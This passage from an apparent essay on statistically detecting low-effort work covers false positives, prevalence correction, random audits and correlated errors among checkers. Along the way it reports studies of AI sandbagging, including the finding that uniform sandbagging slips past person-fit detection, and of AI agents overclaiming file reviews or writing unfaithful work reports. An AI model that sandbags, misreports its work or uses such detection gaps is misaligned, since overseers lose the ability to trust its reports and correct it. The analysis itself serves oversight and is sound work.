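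The three detectors that use a model's internal activity or the probabilities of its answers had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies and 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. If each detector's false positive and false negative rates are equal, precision at 10% prevalence falls from 32–39% on instructed lies to 10–17% on trained ones. At 10% precision, a flagged response is no more likely to be a lie than one picked at random. A fourth detector, which read the models' written reasoning, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models knew they were lying, which favored that detector.

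### When low effort looks like low ability

A detector can also fail because shirking resembles honest work by someone with a different level of ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, show this with a method from educational testing. Item response theory assigns each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The probability of passing a question is

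Pr(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Once these values are known, a statistic called person-fit measures how plausible someone's pattern of answers is given their estimated ability. A student who fails easy questions and passes hard ones has poor person-fit even if her total score is ordinary.

The researchers applied this to sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance of an AI system on a test. They used 196 harmful requests, which a model passes by refusing. Their sandbagging models had instructions to be as cautious as possible because someone was evaluating them. These models therefore scored higher than usual, and they stand in for sandbagging only in that they hid their normal behavior. Some applied the instruction to every request, some only to the category of harm where they were weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The instruction also came in three versions: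 a plain one, one that gave the model a persona, and one that described an incentive. The researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models. It flagged the following numbers of sandbagging runs:

| Where the model changed its behavior | Plain | Persona | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Only after the trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
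| Every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Person-fit can detect a model that changes its behavior in one category, because the result is an odd mixture of answers. It has little to detect when a model changes everywhere, since the answers are roughly those of an ordinary but more cautious model. The incentive version was an exception, for unclear reasons. The size of that exception is very uncertain with about ten runs per cell, since 2 of 11 is consistent with a true rate from 2% to 52%, and 7 of 10 with one from 35% to 93%. At 10% prevalence, the rates for the plain instruction give a precision of 50% if the sandbagging is limited to one category and 17% if it is uniform.

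Uniform sandbagging is easier to detect by comparing a model with its own past performance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each model's estimated ability on a 40-item test with its earlier estimate, which caught 84% of the uniform runs. Flagging a model that fails either test caught 94% to 97% of sandbagging runs of every kind. However, this combines the false positives of both tests and requires a record from a time when the model was behaving normally. That record doesn't exist for a new model and is misleading if the model has always sandbagged.

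The same resemblance causes false accusations when genuine workers lack ability, as it did for the head-injured patients in Rüsseler and colleagues' memory test. A false positive rate is an average over the kinds of genuine worker in the sample. Suppose a detector flags 2% of genuine experienced workers and 20% of genuine beginners. If beginners are 10% of the genuine workers in the test, the false positive rate is 3.8%. If they are 60% in deployment, the rate rises to 12.8%. At 10% prevalence and a true positive rate of 70%, precision drops from 67% to 38%, and beginners receive most of the additional false accusations.

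Experimenters can look for this problem by including difficult genuine cases. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepared models, some of which underperformed unless a prompt contained a password, and a blue team tried to identify the underperforming ones. Unlike in earlier games, the red team could also design harmless models to provoke false accusations. The false positive rate on such models will probably be higher than on ordinary ones, so it is more useful for finding where a detector goes wrong than for predicting its precision in normal use.

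### Which way precision moves

Most of these differences make precision in use lower than the test suggests, but some make it higher. Shirking can be thought of as effort below some level. In a diligent crowd, most genuine workers are far above that level, so the detector flags few of them. The rare shirkers tend to be only just below it, so the detector also misses more of them.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models the same problem in medical tests. When prevalence falls because the whole population has become healthier, sensitivity falls, while specificity and the likelihood ratio of a positive result rise. Likelihood ratios change tenfold across the range of prevalences in the model. So when an overseer moves a detector from a careless crowd to a diligent one, precision drops less than a calculation with fixed error rates predicts. This effect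 may not appear if the rare shirkers are instead a separate group who do no work at all.

The running example shows how large such shifts can be. The changed error rates below are invented, and prevalence is 10% throughout:

| Difference from the test | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flags per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% | 1,600 | 44% |
| Shirkers are subtler | 35% | 10% | 1,250 | 28% |
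| More genuine workers look like shirkers | 70% | 20% | 2,500 | 28% |
| Shirkers copy one source and the detector is peer-based | 50% | 20% | 2,300 | 22% |
| Both groups are easier to tell apart | 80% | 5% | 1,250 | 64% |

Halving the true positive rate and doubling the false positive rate reduce precision by the same amount, because both halve the likelihood ratio. But the first lowers the number of flags and the second raises it. Unless the overseer checks some of the work, she sees only the number of flags, and she can't determine what changed from that number alone. The detector raises 1,250 flags if shirkers become subtler, with a precision of 28%, but also if the two groups become easier to tell apart, with a precision of 64%. It raises 2,500 flags if more genuine workers look like shirkers, but also if its error rates stay the same and prevalence rises to 25%, in which case 70% of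 the flags are correct.

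## Measuring how common low effort really is

To interpret a flag or choose a threshold, an overseer needs an estimate of prevalence. The flag rate is the easiest number to get, but it can be far from the prevalence. The detector in the running example flags 10% of a batch with no low-effort work and 70% of a batch with only low-effort work, so its flag rate equals the prevalence only when both are 25%. The flag rate is too high when prevalence is below 25% and too low when it is above.

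Language models that grade answers have the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge would score a model that is always wrong at 30% and one that is always right at 90%. It overrates any model whose true accuracy is below 75%.

### Correcting the flag rate

Write *f* for the flag rate, which is the denominator of Bayes' rule:

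*f* = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR)

With no low-effort work, the flag rate is the false positive rate. Each percentage point of prevalence then adds TPR − FPR, or 0.6 points in the running example. Solving for π gives

π = (*f* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It is exact if the overseer knows both error rates, but small mistakes in them can change the answer completely. Suppose the detector flags 12% of a batch:

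| Assumed false positive rate | Prevalence if TPR is 50% | If TPR is 70% | If TPR is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9.5% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 11% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 13% | −2.7% | −1.8% | −1.3% |

If a detector flags 12% of responses and has a true positive rate of 70%, the estimated share of low-effort responses is 3.3% when the false positive rate is 10% and zero when it is 12%. A balanced test with 500 genuine responses can't reliably distinguish these two rates, because its estimate of the false positive rate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

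Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula for the total uncertainty. If an overseer runs the detector on *n* outputs and measured its error rates on *m* low-effort and *r* genuine responses, the variance of the estimate is

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m* + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*r*] / (TPR − FPR)²

If a detector flags 12% of 10,000 outputs and was tested on 500 genuine and 500 low-effort responses, the estimate of 3.3% has a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval from about −1% to 8%. About 94% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, so running the detector on more outputs would hardly help. Testing it on 10,000 genuine responses instead of 500 would cut the standard error to 0.7 points.

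Edwards and colleagues' example shows how much the corrected estimate can depend on a few people. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Another study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and correctly gave a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. If the one false positive among those 32 people had tested negative, the estimate would be 5.7%, and one more false positive would have put it below zero.

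Negative estimates are common, as Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*. Researchers often replace them with zero. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments make similar points, and sets the corrected share to zero when the model calls fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. That cutoff is the false positive rate measured on 94 pairs, 3 of which the model got wrong, so the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. A zero produced this way can hide a real prevalence of a few percent. A flag rate well below the assumed false positive rate is better treated as a sign that the assumed rate doesn't apply to this batch.

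The correction also fails when a detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that checked AI agents handling transactions and raised no flags on one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about prevalence, which is a little too strong. If a judge had an independent 20% chance of catching each bad turn, zero flags in 1,000 turns would put prevalence below about 1.5%. But the paper's figure of about 20% is the share of defect patterns that the judge caught. A judge may miss some patterns every time they occur, in which case zero flags would be uninformative about how common those patterns are, however many turns it checked.

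### Borrowed error rates

An overseer who measures the detector's error rates once and uses them to compare two groups can find a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose 5% of the work is low-effort in both team A and team B, but the detector flags 10% of A's genuine work and 13% of B's, perhaps because more of B's members write in a second language. If she uses the 10% rate for both, she will correctly estimate 5% for A but get 9.8% for B.

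Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind in comparisons of language models. The gap between a judge's true and false positive rates was 0.38 when it graded one model's answers to biology questions and only 0.09 when it graded another's. The correction divides by this gap, so a gap of 0.09 magnifies any error in the numerator about eleven times. In the harder of the two subjects Fiedler examined closely, a correction with shared error rates gave a confident but wrong answer about which model was more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

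The error rates of peer-based detectors also depend on the prevalence that the overseer is trying to estimate. In the earlier illustration of workers who copy from one chatbot, the detector flags about 28% of workers when 20% shirk and 29% when 50% shirk. Correcting these figures with error rates measured when shirking was rare gives about 25% in both cases, and the overseer could not tell the two cases apart from flags alone, however much data were collected.

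### Auditing a random sample

The most dependable way to measure prevalence is to draw outputs at random and run a trusted check on each, meaning one whose result the overseer accepts as true. For example, an expert could redo the task, or an engineer could look up which files an AI agent actually opened. Checking every output this way would be too much work, but checking a few hundred can bound the prevalence without any assumption about the detector.

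The rule of three, the 3/*n* limit used earlier for false positive rates, also works for prevalence. The chance of finding no low-effort output in *n* audits is (1 − π)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when π is about 3/*n*. Finding no cases in 300 audits therefore allows a prevalence of about 1%, or 100 low-effort outputs in a batch of 10,000. Ruling out a prevalence of 0.1% takes 3,000 audits that find no cases. The uncertainty remains wide when audits do find cases, since three cases in 300 are consistent with prevalences from 0.2% to 2.9%.

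The rarer low effort is, the more audits it takes to measure. Estimating prevalence to within a quarter of its value takes about 60 audits at 50% prevalence, 550 at 10%, and 6,100 at 1%. The estimate also depends on the expert's accuracy. If the expert misses half of the low-effort outputs, finding none in 300 audits is still consistent with a prevalence as high as 2%. If the expert wrongly flags 1% of genuine work, 300 audits will produce about three cases even when none of the outputs were low-effort.

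Auditing only flagged outputs measures precision but not prevalence. In the running example at 1% prevalence, it would reveal the 70 low-effort outputs among the 1,060 flagged ones and none of the 30 among the 8,940 unflagged ones. The overseer should instead sample from both groups and weight each result by the group's size:

prevalence = *f* × (low-effort share of flagged) + (1 − *f*) × (low-effort share of unflagged)

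For 300 audits, the most precise split is about 100 flagged outputs and 200 unflagged ones. The unflagged group gets more because it is so much larger that a small error in its estimated low-effort share has a large effect on the overall estimate. This split gives a standard error of 0.45 points, compared with 0.57 for 300 audits drawn from the whole batch. Matching that precision without the flags would take nearly 200 more audits. The 200 audited unflagged outputs will probably include no more than one or two low-effort ones. If they include none, the unflagged group could still contain as many as 134, nearly twice as many as the detector caught.

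An overseer who has already audited a simple random sample can still use the flags. A method called PPI++, which Fiedler found more stable than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the judge is weak, adjusts the audited share for luck in the draw:

prevalence = audited share + λ × (flag rate of the batch − flag rate of the audited sample)

Suppose 300 audits find 9 low-effort outputs, or 3%, and the detector flags 14% of the audited outputs but only 12% of the whole batch. The sample then probably has a slightly higher rate of low effort than the batch. The best λ here is about 0.18, which lowers the estimate to 2.6%. Because the audits come from the batch itself, the detector's errors can't bias the result. They only limit how much the detector reduces the variance, which falls by about 11% with a detector this weak.

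### Work known to be genuine

A negative control is a sample the overseer knows is free of the kind of low-effort output she is looking for. It lets her measure the detector's false positive rate on material close to her own. If she is looking for answers copied from chatbots, she could run the detector on answers to the same questions from before chatbots were available. If she is looking for workers who skipped the reading, she could pay a group to do the task under supervision.

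Under the correction, the running example's detector needs about 10,000 controls to keep uncertainty in the false positive rate from adding more than half a percentage point to the standard error of prevalence. Supervised work rarely supplies that many. Old material can, but it may differ from current work in topic or style. Supervised workers may also write more carefully than honest workers do at home, so the detector flags fewer of them. The overseer would then underestimate the false positive rate and mistake ordinary haste for shirking.

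Controls remain useful after the initial measurement if she mixes a few hundred into every batch. If the flag rate later rises among the controls too, the detector or the style of genuine work has changed. If it rises only in the rest of the batch, an increase in low effort is more likely.

### What totals can reveal

A batch's flag rate can reveal a change even when individual flags are very unreliable. In 10,000 outputs with no low effort, the example detector raises about 1,000 flags, with a standard error of about 30. If 1% of the outputs are low effort, it raises about 1,060. That increase in the flag rate, from 10% to 10.6%, is about two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a change. But only 6.6% of the flags are correct, so the overseer still has no good grounds to accuse anyone.

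The comparison assumes that she knows the normal rate from a long history. If she has only one earlier batch of the same size, both counts are uncertain and the rise is 1.4 standard errors. The comparison also assumes that errors are independent. If 100 workers submit 100 outputs each and the detector tends to flag the same people repeatedly, the count varies more. With a correlation of 0.05 between the errors on one worker's outputs, the standard error grows from 30 flags to 73, and an increase of 60 is unremarkable. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles similar dependence by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs of comments. An overseer would resample workers in the same way, keeping each worker's outputs together.

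She also has to decide how often she can tolerate a false alarm. If she checks 10,000 outputs a week and investigates whenever the number flagged exceeds 1,060, chance alone will cause about one investigation a year. If prevalence rose to 1% and stayed there, the number flagged would exceed 1,060 in about half of all weeks, so she would probably notice the rise within a month.

Collecting more outputs reduces random error but not error in the assumed false positive rate. With a million outputs, a rise in the share of outputs flagged from 10% to 10.6% is 20 standard errors, so something has changed. 1% of outputs may now be low-effort, or the detector may now flag 10.6% of genuine work. Telling these apart requires controls or audits.

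### How often people fail tests of effort

Studies of people report widely varying rates, partly because they count different things. The largest body of evidence concerns tests psychologists use to check whether a patient is trying. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* (Roor, Peters and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 studies in which 6,484 patients took one of five such tests during ordinary care. The pooled failure rate was 16% (95% interval 14% to 19%).

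The rate varied by setting, from 12% in medical hospitals to 27% in private practice, though only two studies covered private practice. By diagnosis, it ranged from 6% of patients with Parkinson's disease to 33% of those with psychogenic seizures, which resemble epilepsy but have psychological causes. The rate was 10% in four studies that excluded patients with something to gain from a poor result, such as a disability payment, and 16% in the other studies. Incentives plausibly raise the rate, but this is uncertain because the two intervals overlap and many studies didn't report who had an incentive. The choice of test made as much difference as the setting. Patients failed the Word Memory Test 25% of the time and the Test of Memory Malingering 9% of the time.

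These are flag rates. The meta-analysis cites a typical true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 10% for such tests, and applying the Rogan-Gladen correction changes the picture considerably. The table also shows the result if the false positive rate is 5%:

| Group | Failed the test | Corrected, 10% FPR | Corrected, 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 16% | 10% | 17% |
| Patients with possible gains excluded | 10% | 0% | 8% |
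| Medical hospitals | 12% | 3% | 11% |
| Private practice | 27% | 29% | 34% |
| Psychogenic seizures | 33% | 39% | 44% |
| Parkinson's disease | 6% | below zero | 2% |

If the tests wrongly fail 10% of honest patients, those errors alone would account for all the failures among patients with nothing to gain. Roor and colleagues instead treat the failure rates as the prevalence of invalid performance. They calculate that a failed test has a 43% chance of correctly identifying invalid performance in such a patient, and a 57% chance in one who may have an incentive. But if 16% of patients really performed invalidly, the same error rates would produce a failure rate of 19%, not 16%. The 57% is therefore probably too high, unless the tests wrongly fail fewer than 10% of honest patients.

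The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell how accurate clinicians' estimates were. In an early survey, neuropsychologists expected 8% of general clinical referrals to produce invalid results. In a later one, the median estimate was 15%. Roor and colleagues note that the later figure matches their pooled failure rate of 15%, calculated after excluding two groups of patients whose failures were probably false positives. The correction changes that 15% to 8.5% if the false positive rate is 10% and to 15.6% if it is 5%, so we can't conclude from these data that the earlier clinicians were wrong.

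### Careless answers and borrowed ones

Published rates of careless answering in surveys range from 3% to 46%, according to Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026) in *More than just noise*. Most estimates for typical research samples lie between 8% and 12%. Their survey of 1,112 Turkish university students included an item that told them to choose "Neutral", and 126 students, or 11.3%, chose something else. A student who answered at random would have passed one time in five, because the scale had five options. If all careless students answered at random and all careful students passed, the true share was about 14%. But careful students may misread the item, and a careless student who ticks the middle option in every row always passes. The item also detects carelessness only at one point, and a student can be careless in just part of a questionnaire.

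Experimenters often choose higher rates than these. In *A comparison of conventional and resampled personal reliability in detecting careless responding*, for example, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) tested ways to detect careless answers in a simulation where they made 30% of the respondents careless.

There are few good recent figures on how many crowdworkers use language models. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used them for a text summarization task. That estimate is old, and chatbots are especially good at summarization, so it is a poor guide to how many workers now use them for labeling or interviews. The survey in which 44 of 100 researchers had noticed machine-written answers doesn't provide a rate either, because it counts researchers who saw one such answer the same as those who saw hundreds.

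### How often AI agents skip work or misreport it

Researchers can often check an AI agent's claims against a record of its actions, which makes agents much easier to audit than people. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as checking a payment service before release. The files always fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. Even so, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

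In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Of all runs, 54.6% were both incomplete and misleading, and 35.9% contained an explicit false claim of having read everything. The same experiment could therefore be reported with a headline figure of 80% or 36%.

Skipping a file that the agent could have opened is close to low effort as defined here, but these rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to strain thoroughness, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, and they warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general. In that respect, the 67.9% rate is more like a class balance than a prevalence.

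The same experiment suggests a cheap way to audit agents for unread material. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time otherwise. A missed defect is therefore a good flag for unread material, with a true positive rate of 98.2% and a false positive rate of 16.8%. If a company planted similar defects and its agents missed 30% of them, correcting for these error rates would imply that the agents left relevant lines unread in about 16% of cases. The company would first need to measure how often its own agents spot the defects after reading everything, since that depends on the model and on how subtle the defects are.

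A random sample of real work gives a better estimate of prevalence. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, drew sessions at random from a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, then checked one report from each session against the agent's records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%, with a sampling error of about ±4.5 points) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. The published accuracy figures for their detector imply that about 21% of individual claims were unfaithful, so counting claims instead of reports lowers the rate by nearly half. The detector's precision of 91% applies to a set where about a fifth of claims are unfaithful. At 2% prevalence, the same error rates would give a precision of 44%.

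Most of these agents had probably not shirked. Yang and colleagues describe one that merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the result to the wrong repository. Its report was false even though it had done the work. The 37.2% therefore measures unreliable reports, and the share of cases that involved much less work than the task called for must be lower, by an unknown amount.

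Developers' own documents mix examples, test results and monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists cases where the model said it had tested its work end to end when it had not, or reported a security problem based on a test it never ran. These cases show that the behavior occurs, but not how often. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the card that the new model wrote dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time in a targeted test, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. That is good evidence of improvement on the test, but the rate in use depends on how often users' tasks resemble the test.

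In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found some kinds of misbehavior in fewer than 0.01% of completions and no sandbagging. If a monitor catches a share TPR of cases and flags none of *n* completions, the rule of three puts the prevalence below 3/(*n* × TPR). A monitor that catches one case in a hundred therefore needs a hundred times as many completions as a perfect monitor to support the same claim, and sandbagging is meant to be hard to catch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

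### Copies of one model can change together

The rate of low effort can also change faster among AI agents than among people. Suppose each of 1,000 workers independently has a 5% chance of shirking in a given week. The share who shirk will nearly always be between 3.6% and 6.4%. If the workers are instead copies of one model, and each week there is a 5% chance that something makes them all shirk, the average over many weeks is still 5%, but the share in any one week is either zero or 100%.

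Most cases lie in between. If *n* workers each shirk with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the share who shirk is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n* )

With 1,000 independent workers and *p* = 5%, the standard deviation of the low-effort rate is 0.7 percentage points. A correlation of only 0.1 between workers raises it to 6.9 points, about the same as with ten independent workers. People's habits are correlated too, for example when word of a useful chatbot spreads, but they learn of it at different times and respond differently. Copies of a model have the same weights and usually the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and default settings, so one edit can reach all of them within hours. A feature of the task, like the trigger phrase in the sandbagging experiment described earlier, can also affect them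 all.

A single decision can change the effort behind a very large number of outputs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the company lowered its coding agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4, 2026, because the agent sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users could change the setting, but most kept the default. Fortune (2026) adds that some subscribers to related products couldn't change it, and that since February the model had also been deciding how much to reason about each task. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7 after complaints. In its tests, medium effort had made the model only slightly less capable, so this was a mild reduction across most of a service, not a jump from almost no shirking to almost universal shirking.

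When Smyth and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each task, the same model sometimes read every file and sometimes didn't. Coverage also depended strongly on the task. A model may therefore be careless in nearly all of one customer's work and almost none of another's, so an average across the two would be inaccurate for both.

A large audit of one model in one week is good evidence of how common low effort is for that version, with those settings, on those tasks. It may be worthless after an update. An overseer should keep separate estimates for each version and kind of task, and audit again whenever either changes.

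Because a model's outputs are correlated, flags on some of them are also evidence about the rest. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are low-effort in its normal state, but there is a 1% chance that it is in a bad state where 90% are. The example detector flags 10.6% of outputs in the normal state and 64% in the bad one. If it flags 6 of 10 outputs, the chance that the model is in the bad state rises from 1% to about 93%, provided that the detector's errors are independent. Six flags among ten unrelated people would be much weaker evidence about an eleventh. This inference requires a detector that scores each output separately. One that compares outputs with each other may raise fewer flags than before if a thousand copies of the model all agree.

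An overseer can also rerun a fixed set of tasks with known answers every day and watch for a drop, but this detects only problems that affect similar tasks. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its internal use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. Three changes had affected different groups of users on different dates. The company now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt. It also tested removing single lines from that prompt and found that an instruction to keep answers short had lowered scores on one test by 3%, a drop that weeks of earlier testing had missed.

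## Combining flags and adding a second check

When a single flag is too weak to act on, an overseer can check the output again or look at flags on the same author's other outputs. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds of low effort by its own likelihood ratio. Several weak signals can therefore combine into strong evidence, though they add much less if they share the same errors.

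### Checking the flagged outputs again

At 1% prevalence, the running example's detector flags 1,060 of 10,000 outputs, and 70 of those flags are correct. Suppose the flagged outputs then go through a more careful check that catches 90% of low-effort outputs and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If its errors are independent of the detector's, it confirms 63 of the 70 correct flags and about 50 of the 990 false ones, which raises precision from 6.6% to 56%. In odds form, this is 1/99 × 7 × 18, or about 1.27, where 7 and 18 are the likelihood ratios of the detector and the second check. The same arithmetic underlies the rules at the machine-learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS that require corroboration before acting on a flag.

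Reversing the order of the checks would leave the same 63 correct flags and 50 false ones, but the careful check would have to examine 10,000 outputs instead of 1,060. Either order misses 37 of the 100 low-effort outputs.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this "AND" rule with an "OR" rule, which counts a case as positive if either test is positive. In the example, the OR rule would catch 97% of low-effort outputs, but its precision would be only 6.3%. The OR rule is more useful where low effort is common and the overseer wants to know which outputs she can trust. At 90% prevalence, adding the second check under this rule lowers the low-effort share of unflagged outputs from 75% to 24%.

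How many flags in a row would it take to reach a target precision *q*? Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, derives the number from Bayes' rule:

*n* = ln[ *q*(1 − π) / ((1 − *q*)π) ] / ln(TPR / FPR)

To reach 90% precision at 1% prevalence, the example detector needs 3.5 flags, which rounds up to four. Only 24% of low-effort outputs would get four flags in a row. Repeated positives lead to certainty as long as the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. Balayla is wrong to state that they do so only if the true positive rate is above 50%. For example, a detector that catches 30% of low-effort outputs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones reaches 90% precision at the same prevalence after two independent flags.

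The formula assumes that errors are independent, and Balayla warns that they may not be when the same test is repeated under the same conditions. Running a detector a second time adds no information if it always gives the same text the same score.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

If the two checks' false flags are correlated, the share of genuine outputs that both flag is

FPR₁ × FPR₂ + ρ × √( FPR₁(1 − FPR₁) × FPR₂(1 − FPR₂) )

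where ρ is the correlation. Even a small correlation matters, because the product it adds to is tiny. In the example, with 63 correct flags in every row:

| Correlation between false flags | Genuine outputs flagged by both | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 114 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 244 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 373 | 14% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 495 | 11% |

A shared sensitivity to style can produce such a correlation. Suppose a tenth of genuine outputs are terse, and two language models both tend to misclassify terse outputs as low-effort. The first flags 55% of terse genuine outputs and 5% of the others. The second flags 32% and 2%. Their overall false positive rates are still 10% and 5%, but both flag 183 genuine outputs instead of the 50 expected if their errors were independent, and precision is 26%. The second check reduces the number of false accusations, but 95% of those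 that remain fall on people who wrote tersely, up from 55% with the first model alone.

Language models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, but difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall. If the false flags from two effort checks had the same correlation of 0.39, precision in the example would be 17%.

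Choosing models from different companies helps only somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Choosing dissimilar models gives modest gains. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, with 3.2 instead of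 4.6 per hundred on one of them. All these studies used questions with known answers, so the correlations for judgments of effort could be higher or lower.

Tests of human effort have the same problem. Lace, Merz and Galioto (2021), in *Examining the Clinical Utility of Selected Memory-Based Embedded Performance Validity Tests*, used four scores from ordinary memory tests to try to identify multiple sclerosis patients who were not doing their best. Each score alone had an AUC between 0.58 and 0.62, and combinations reached only 0.61 to 0.64. Four independent, normally distributed scores with AUCs of 0.60 would together reach about 0.69. But only 33 patients in the sample failed the effort test used as the standard, so the study's AUCs are imprecise.

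An overseer should therefore measure the second check's error rates on outputs that the first has flagged. If the second check wrongly flags 5% of all genuine outputs but 30% of those that the first detector wrongly flagged, she should use the 30% rate. To get 200 wrongly flagged outputs from the example detector, she needs about 2,000 outputs known to be genuine. The two checks are likely to share fewer errors if the second uses a different kind of evidence, such as a log of the files an agent opened, which doesn't depend on how tersely the agent writes.

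### From outputs to authors

An overseer who has many outputs from each author can count flags per author. This requires distinguishing the share of authors who shirk from the share of those authors' outputs that are low-effort. Suppose 500 authors submit 20 outputs each, and 100 of the 10,000 outputs are low-effort. Those 100 could come from five authors who shirked on everything, 25 who shirked on a fifth of their outputs, or 100 who shirked on one output each. The output-level prevalence is 1% in all three cases.

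The next table shows how rules based on the number of flags perform if the detector's errors are independent:

| Flags needed, out of 20 | Fully genuine authors accused | Caught if they shirk on all 20 | Caught if they shirk on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 61% | 100% | 98% |
| 4 | 13% | 100% | 72% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 100% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 99.9% | 2.4% |

An author who shirks on everything gets 14 flags on average, and a fully genuine author gets two, so a threshold of six separates them almost perfectly. An author who shirks on a fifth of the outputs averages 4.4 flags, so the same threshold misses nearly four in five such authors.

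Even a 1.1% false positive rate is high when few authors shirk. If five authors shirk on everything, the six-flag rule catches all five but also wrongly flags five or six of the 495 genuine authors. Requiring eight flags still catches essentially all five and reduces the expected number of false accusations to 0.2, for a precision of 96%. If the same 100 low-effort outputs come from 25 authors, the eight-flag rule will probably catch at most one of them. An overseer can't choose the best rule from the output-level prevalence alone if she doesn't know whether the low-effort outputs come from a few authors or many.

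The threshold also has to grow with the number of outputs, because otherwise the most prolific genuine authors are the most likely to be accused. A genuine author with 100 outputs gets ten flags on average, so 94% of such authors would reach a fixed threshold of six.

Counting flags doesn't remove errors that recur across an author's outputs. Suppose all the terse outputs in the earlier example come from the same tenth of genuine authors. The detector flags 55% of their work, so the six-flag rule accuses 99% of them. The rule would then accuse about 10% of all genuine authors, instead of the 1.1% in the table. More outputs would make this worse, since they would only add evidence that these authors write tersely. Comparing an author's work with samples she wrote under supervision would help, because the terseness would appear in both.

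### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

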